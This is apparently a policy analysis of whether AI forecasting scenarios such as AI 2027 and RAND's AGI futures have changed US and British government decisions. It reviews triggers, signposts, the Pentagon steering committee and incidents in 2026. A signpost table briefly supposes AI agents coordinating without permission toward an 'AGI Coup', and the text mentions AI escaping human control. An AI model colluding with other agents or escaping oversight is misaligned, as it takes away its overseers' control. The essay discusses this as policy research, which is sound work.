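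They propose two triggers for reassessing plans that assume AGI is far off. One is AI systems completing software projects that last several weeks on their own, and the other is AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. They also warn against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically, because AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable without much change in policy. These positions are consistent if crossing a trigger requires officials to review the plan rather than take a particular action. The trigger is then a signpost in Dewar and colleagues' sense.

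### One trigger against current measurements

In October 2026, whether AI systems have automated more than half of AI research depends on who counts and what they count.

| Measure of AI's share in AI research | Value | Past 50 percent? |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged at Anthropic that its model Claude wrote, May 2026 | Over 80 percent | Yes |
| Anthropic's research and development work that Claude "leads," February 2026 | Under 1 percent | No |
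| The same measure, August 2026 | 26 percent | No |

Anthropic published the figure for code in *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026) and the others in a September post on the pace of AI development. If the share that Claude leads kept rising by about four percentage points a month, it would pass 50 percent around February 2027. The rise could easily speed up or stall, and two readings are too few to establish a trend.

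Anthropic measured its own progress and used its own models to make the ratings, so there is good reason to want an outside check. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Today's tools are much better, but the trial shows how badly people can judge their own gains. Sarma and colleagues add that automating more of the work does not guarantee faster results, since laboratories may need the extra help just to maintain their current pace.

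The other trigger has a clearer unit, but the test for it is reaching the limit of what it can measure. METR measures the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system completes half the time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. "Several weeks" means at least 80 working hours, which is five times as long, or about 2.3 doublings. Recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months, and the longer record since 2019 puts it at about seven. Counting from March 2026, when METR tested the model, the trigger would come between the end of 2026 and the middle of 2027, or sooner if the true figure was already well above 16 hours.

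This trigger could be met without anyone noticing. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current set has too few long tasks. A government that adopted the trigger would therefore have to pay for longer tests first, and it takes time to build an 80-hour software project that can be scored reliably.

### Signposts for which future is coming

Sarma and colleagues recommend watching five indicators: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, the automation of AI research, economic gains, spending on computing, and abilities that matter for security. In their security entry for early 2026, they wrote that AI systems had limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own. The attack on Hugging Face came about five months later, which supports their warning that annual assessments may be too slow.

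These indicators mostly measure how fast AI is improving. They would help a planner judge whether the timeline in *AI 2027* is early or late, but they provide little evidence about which of RAND's futures is emerging. To judge that, an agency needs signposts tied to the factors that determine which future occurs.

| What to watch | Future it would point toward | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
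| The cost of matching the best system of a year earlier falls sharply | The Wild Frontier | Copying an old system may stay much cheaper than building the newest one |
| Chinese factories produce advanced chips in large numbers | Cold War 2 | China may report more than it makes |
| Agents from different developers coordinate without permission outside tests | The AGI Coup | One badly designed system could explain a single case |
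| Washington takes over the security or management of private laboratories | The New '90s | It might respond to one incident and later withdraw |
| Chinese officials describe the chip controls as a threat to national survival | Mushroom Cloud Computing | Officials may exaggerate to gain concessions |

None of these signposts would settle the matter alone. The table also has no signposts for the futures RAND left out, so an agency should add at least one for working cooperation, such as American and Chinese inspectors visiting each other's data centers.

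## Whether AI scenario sets have changed government decisions

As of early December 2026, no public record shows that any of the main scenario sets on advanced AI has changed a government decision. Proof could be, for example, a decision paper that gives the scenario as a reason, or dated drafts in which an option appears or disappears after officials used the set. A budget request that cites the scenario would also count, as would testimony about a particular choice with enough names and dates to be checked. Records that an official read a set, attended a briefing or praised the work are much weaker evidence.

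Each candidate also has rival explanations, because real events gave officials plenty of other reasons to change their minds in 2025 and 2026.

| Candidate | Highest step on the ladder with any evidence | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Vice President JD Vance and *AI 2027* | First (beliefs), weakly | A briefing on what AI systems could already do |
| The Pentagon's AI futures steering committee | None | A surprise from a Chinese company, and lobbying |
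| British officials and AI 2030 | None, only a stated purpose | The events of 2023 |
| RAND's Day After AGI exercises | First, probable but unmeasured | Participants already interested in the subject |
| A US Army exercise and Project ARIA | Third (decisions), on the Army's word | Existing pressure to adopt AI |

### The vice president and *AI 2027*

Vance is the most senior official linked to one of the sets. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian article, reports that he seemed to refer to *AI 2027* in May 2025 while discussing the AI arms race with China. The remark almost certainly came from his interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), which also touched on AI. Six days earlier, on May 15, Douthat had interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo,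 the scenario's lead author, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025).

Vance may well have read *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Its writers would count that as a success, because they hoped to start "a broad conversation" and stated that they were not recommending a policy. But the lack of a recommendation also makes their influence on policy hard to detect, because a reader could conclude from the story that companies must slow down or that the United States must stay ahead of China.

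The administration mostly chose speed. In a January 2026 strategy memo, the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, described the military's adoption of AI as a race. *The NDAA*, by the legal researchers Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), quotes the department's judgment that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Similar reasoning leads to disaster in one of the two endings of *AI 2027*.

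Vance became visibly worried in April 2026, eleven months after the interview. Gokmen (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos throws White House AI strategy into 'chaos'*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that a White House briefing had raised Vance's concern about new AI abilities. Vance then told the heads of the largest AI companies that models like Anthropic's Mythos, which can find software vulnerabilities by itself, could enable cyberattacks that local governments were not ready for. Officials put the national cyber director in charge of the response, asked Anthropic to pause wider access to Mythos, and considered an executive order to create formal oversight.

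The briefing is the simplest explanation for the warnings and the requests, which came soon after it and concerned a real system. *AI 2027* describes a model that could break into servers, so it may have made Vance quicker to take the briefing seriously. Only a record of what he thought about the subject between the two dates could show whether it did.

Even a real change in Vance's beliefs had a limited effect on policy. In June, *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (The Atlantic, 2026) said it was unclear how his views might become policy. *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (Axios, 2026) contrasted his unease with the administration's support for deregulation. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that on September 29 Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating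 them.

The AI Futures Project also seems to expect events to persuade Washington. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, shares several authors with *AI 2027* but, unlike that scenario, openly recommends a policy: an agreement with China to delay superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a co-author of *AI 2027*, explains that in the new scenario several "Mythos moments" convince the American government that it is losing control. The team drew on discussions with policymakers, so officials also had some influence on the scenario.

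### The AI futures steering committee

Congress ordered the Pentagon to prepare for AGI in section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual defense policy law enacted on December 18, 2025. The section gave the defense secretary until April 1, 2026, to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, 2025). The law names 13 officials to the committee, including the second-ranking officers of the services and the Pentagon's chief AI officer.

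The committee must write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that approach AGI. It must also analyze where the technology is heading over several time horizons, how adversaries might use it, and how the military could defend itself. Its strategy must include measurable goals that can guide budgets, which gives the committee a direct way to influence spending.

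The law never mentions scenarios. Its closest provision is the duty to assess adversaries' "possible" paths, which a committee could hardly do with one forecast. The list of members omits the under secretary for policy and the director of CAPE, whose offices produced the planning scenarios and data for SSA, though the secretary may add both. Lawfare points out that the law also doesn't define AGI. This matters because the advice in RAND's exercises varied with the definition.

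Scenarios may have helped create the committee. Senator Mike Rounds introduced an earlier version, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (2025), on July 31, 2025, the same month RAND published its eight futures. The timing proves little, since the same ideas appeared in many other papers and interviews. Advocates were also pushing for the committee. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, from the lobbying group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists section 1535 among the group's successes.

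In a March 2026 letter to the defense secretary about the committee, Senator Jim Banks cited a real event: the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised much of the national security community the year before (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). Banks does reason like a scenario planner. He writes that nobody knows how fast AI will improve and that the department should prepare for "a variety of possibilities." He also asks which indicators, such as power use or chip shipments, would reveal a secret Chinese AI project. These indicators are signposts, though he doesn't call them that or cite a scenario for them.

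Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by June 30 that the Pentagon had set up the committee or that it had met, though the law does not require the Pentagon to announce either. The committee has no staff or budget of its own. It must meet at least once every three months, so if it first met at the end of June, it might hold only three meetings before its report to Congress is due on January 31, 2027.

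The public record of one committee member, chief AI officer Cameron Stanley, suggests that his attention was elsewhere. In May, he described the Pentagon's AI strategy to a House subcommittee. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, does not mention the committee, AGI or scenarios. He credits the strategy to seven years of lessons from Project Maven, which uses AI to find targets in drone footage, and says that the 2026 campaign against Iran was confirming them. These omissions are only modest evidence because the hearing was about current programs. In September, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, he rejected calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament," so he had taken a public position on a central question in *AI 2027* before the committee reported.

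The Pentagon has let a body similar to the steering committee lapse. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) describes an audit in which GAO found that a council on the responsible use of AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the auditors that other priorities had interfered. The steering committee has an advantage because the law sets how often it must meet, while the council still had no charter.

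Congress required the Pentagon to publish the unclassified part of the committee's report. Readers can check whether the report compares policies across several futures or assumes one, and whether any recommendation would change if AGI came five years later. If the report uses scenarios, that would be evidence that the options considered had changed, which is the second step on the ladder. Evidence for the third step would have to come from budgets.

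### Exercises for officials

The British government wrote the AI 2030 scenarios for its own officials, so in principle their use should be easier to trace than that of a think tank's set. But knowing their intended readers does not establish what any department did with them. Good evidence of influence would be a paper to ministers that compared options across the five futures and recommended something different from the previous draft. A reviewer would still have to consider whether other pressures contributed to the change, such as the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the international AI safety summit that Britain hosted in November 2023.

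RAND has reached more people in person. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd lead its work on AGI, which they launched in December 2023. *On the Geopolitics of AGI* explains that the purpose is to ask how the US government should respond to AGI. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports "hundreds" of simulations for policymakers, company leaders, academics and foreign partners, but it does not give the number of officials or name any decision that followed. RAND's operating income and donations fund the center, so officials who attend have given some of their time, but their agencies have not made the repeated spending decisions that count in favor of Shell's scenarios.

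Some participants probably changed their minds, as the transportation experts did after a single day with scenarios. But people who accept an invitation to an AGI exercise may already take the subject seriously. RAND is unusually well placed to test whether the exercise changes minds, because it runs enough sessions to compare the exercise with ordinary briefings through random assignment.

The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* makes the strongest claim that an exercise led to a program. It credits an earlier tabletop exercise with launching Project ARIA, the Army Rapid Implementation of Artificial Intelligence. The project's three parts are a collection of AI models for troops in the field, AI agents that automate budget work, and AI management of supplies. The Army held a second exercise, on cyber defense, at the Pentagon in April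 2026.

If the claim is accurate, the exercise reached the third step. But "launched" could mean that the exercise produced the idea, or that leaders used it to start something they had already planned. The Army was also under pressure to adopt AI, since President Trump had made American dominance in AI official policy in January 2025. A list of the Army's planned AI projects from the week before the exercise would help show which meaning is right.

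The case is also weak evidence about the main AI sets. Project ARIA uses available technology and doesn't depend on AGI. The exercises bring military leaders together with industry executives, who have a commercial interest in more adoption. Both groups would be much less receptive to a scenario in which AI escapes human control, so success with one kind of scenario doesn't imply success with the other.

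### Incidents in 2026

The months after the attack on Hugging Face are a useful test because officials suddenly had to make decisions about dangers that scenario writers had described. In a survey released on September 2, dozens of current and former officials put the chance that humans will lose control of AI at 10 percent or more (DiMolfetta 2026, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*). Nearly half of the respondents had served in the Defense Department. The survey recorded their beliefs only once, a few weeks after the attack became public, so we can't tell from it whether scenarios, the attack or something else had persuaded them.

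Even the incidents led to little action at first. In mid-September, Sanger and Volz reported in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that the government had made almost no substantive response to the attack, a public letter from more than 1,300 computer scientists, or calls from AI executives for a slowdown. Scenarios are unlikely to prompt action from a government that is slow to react to a real break-in.

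Scenarios might still matter when a crisis forces a decision. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive." If he is right, officials act when an incident forces them to, and scenarios can at most affect which options they have ready. Turnbull's account of Britain during the 1973 oil crisis is consistent with this.

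If that theory is right, the measures that officials adopted in 2026 should have appeared in a scenario first. The most prominent measure, the White House accord of September 29, did not. *AI 2027* did include talks with China, but governments often open talks about dangerous technology without needing a scenario to suggest it.

The largest military decision of the autumn was about weapons that already exist. On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months later, the leaders of a Pentagon effort called Project Agincourt set deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). No AI scenario set has surfaced as a reason for the command. When Stanley defended the Pentagon's spending on autonomous weapons in May, he cited Ukraine's cheap drones and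 the waste of firing a multimillion-dollar missile at a $20,000 drone. Leaders in the 2011 strategy review also preferred evidence from current operations to scenarios about the future.

### How much the silence proves

Outsiders would not necessarily know if an AI scenario had changed a decision. The Pentagon classifies its planning scenarios, so its staff could have written one about AGI and tested a budget against it in secret. The steering committee may also put part of its report in a classified annex. Information can also take years to come out. GAO published its detailed findings on SSA more than 16 years after the process began, and historians were still learning from Shell's papers half a century after the oil shock.

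By December 2026, *AI 2027* had been public for only 20 months and RAND's eight futures for only 17. In 2018, the services finished the analysis for their next budget request by August, and the request went to Congress early the following year. On that calendar, RAND's futures came too late to shape the fiscal 2027 request. The first request they could realistically have influenced is the fiscal 2028 request, which should reach Congress in early 2027.

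If changes to defense decisions rarely become public, finding no public trace of one is only weak evidence that AI scenario sets have had no effect. As a rough illustration, suppose a reader starts with a 30 percent chance that some AI scenario set has changed a defense decision, and thinks such a change would have a 20 percent chance of leaving a public trace within two years. Finding no trace in that time should lower the reader's estimate to (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7), or about 26 percent. If the chance of a trace were 80 percent, as it might be in a more open department, finding none would lower the estimate to about 8 percent.

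The chance of a trace may be somewhat higher than 20 percent, because scenario writers benefit from publicizing their successes. The Army readily credited its exercise with leading to a new program. Even if RAND promised its participants confidentiality, it could still describe a changed decision without naming the agency.
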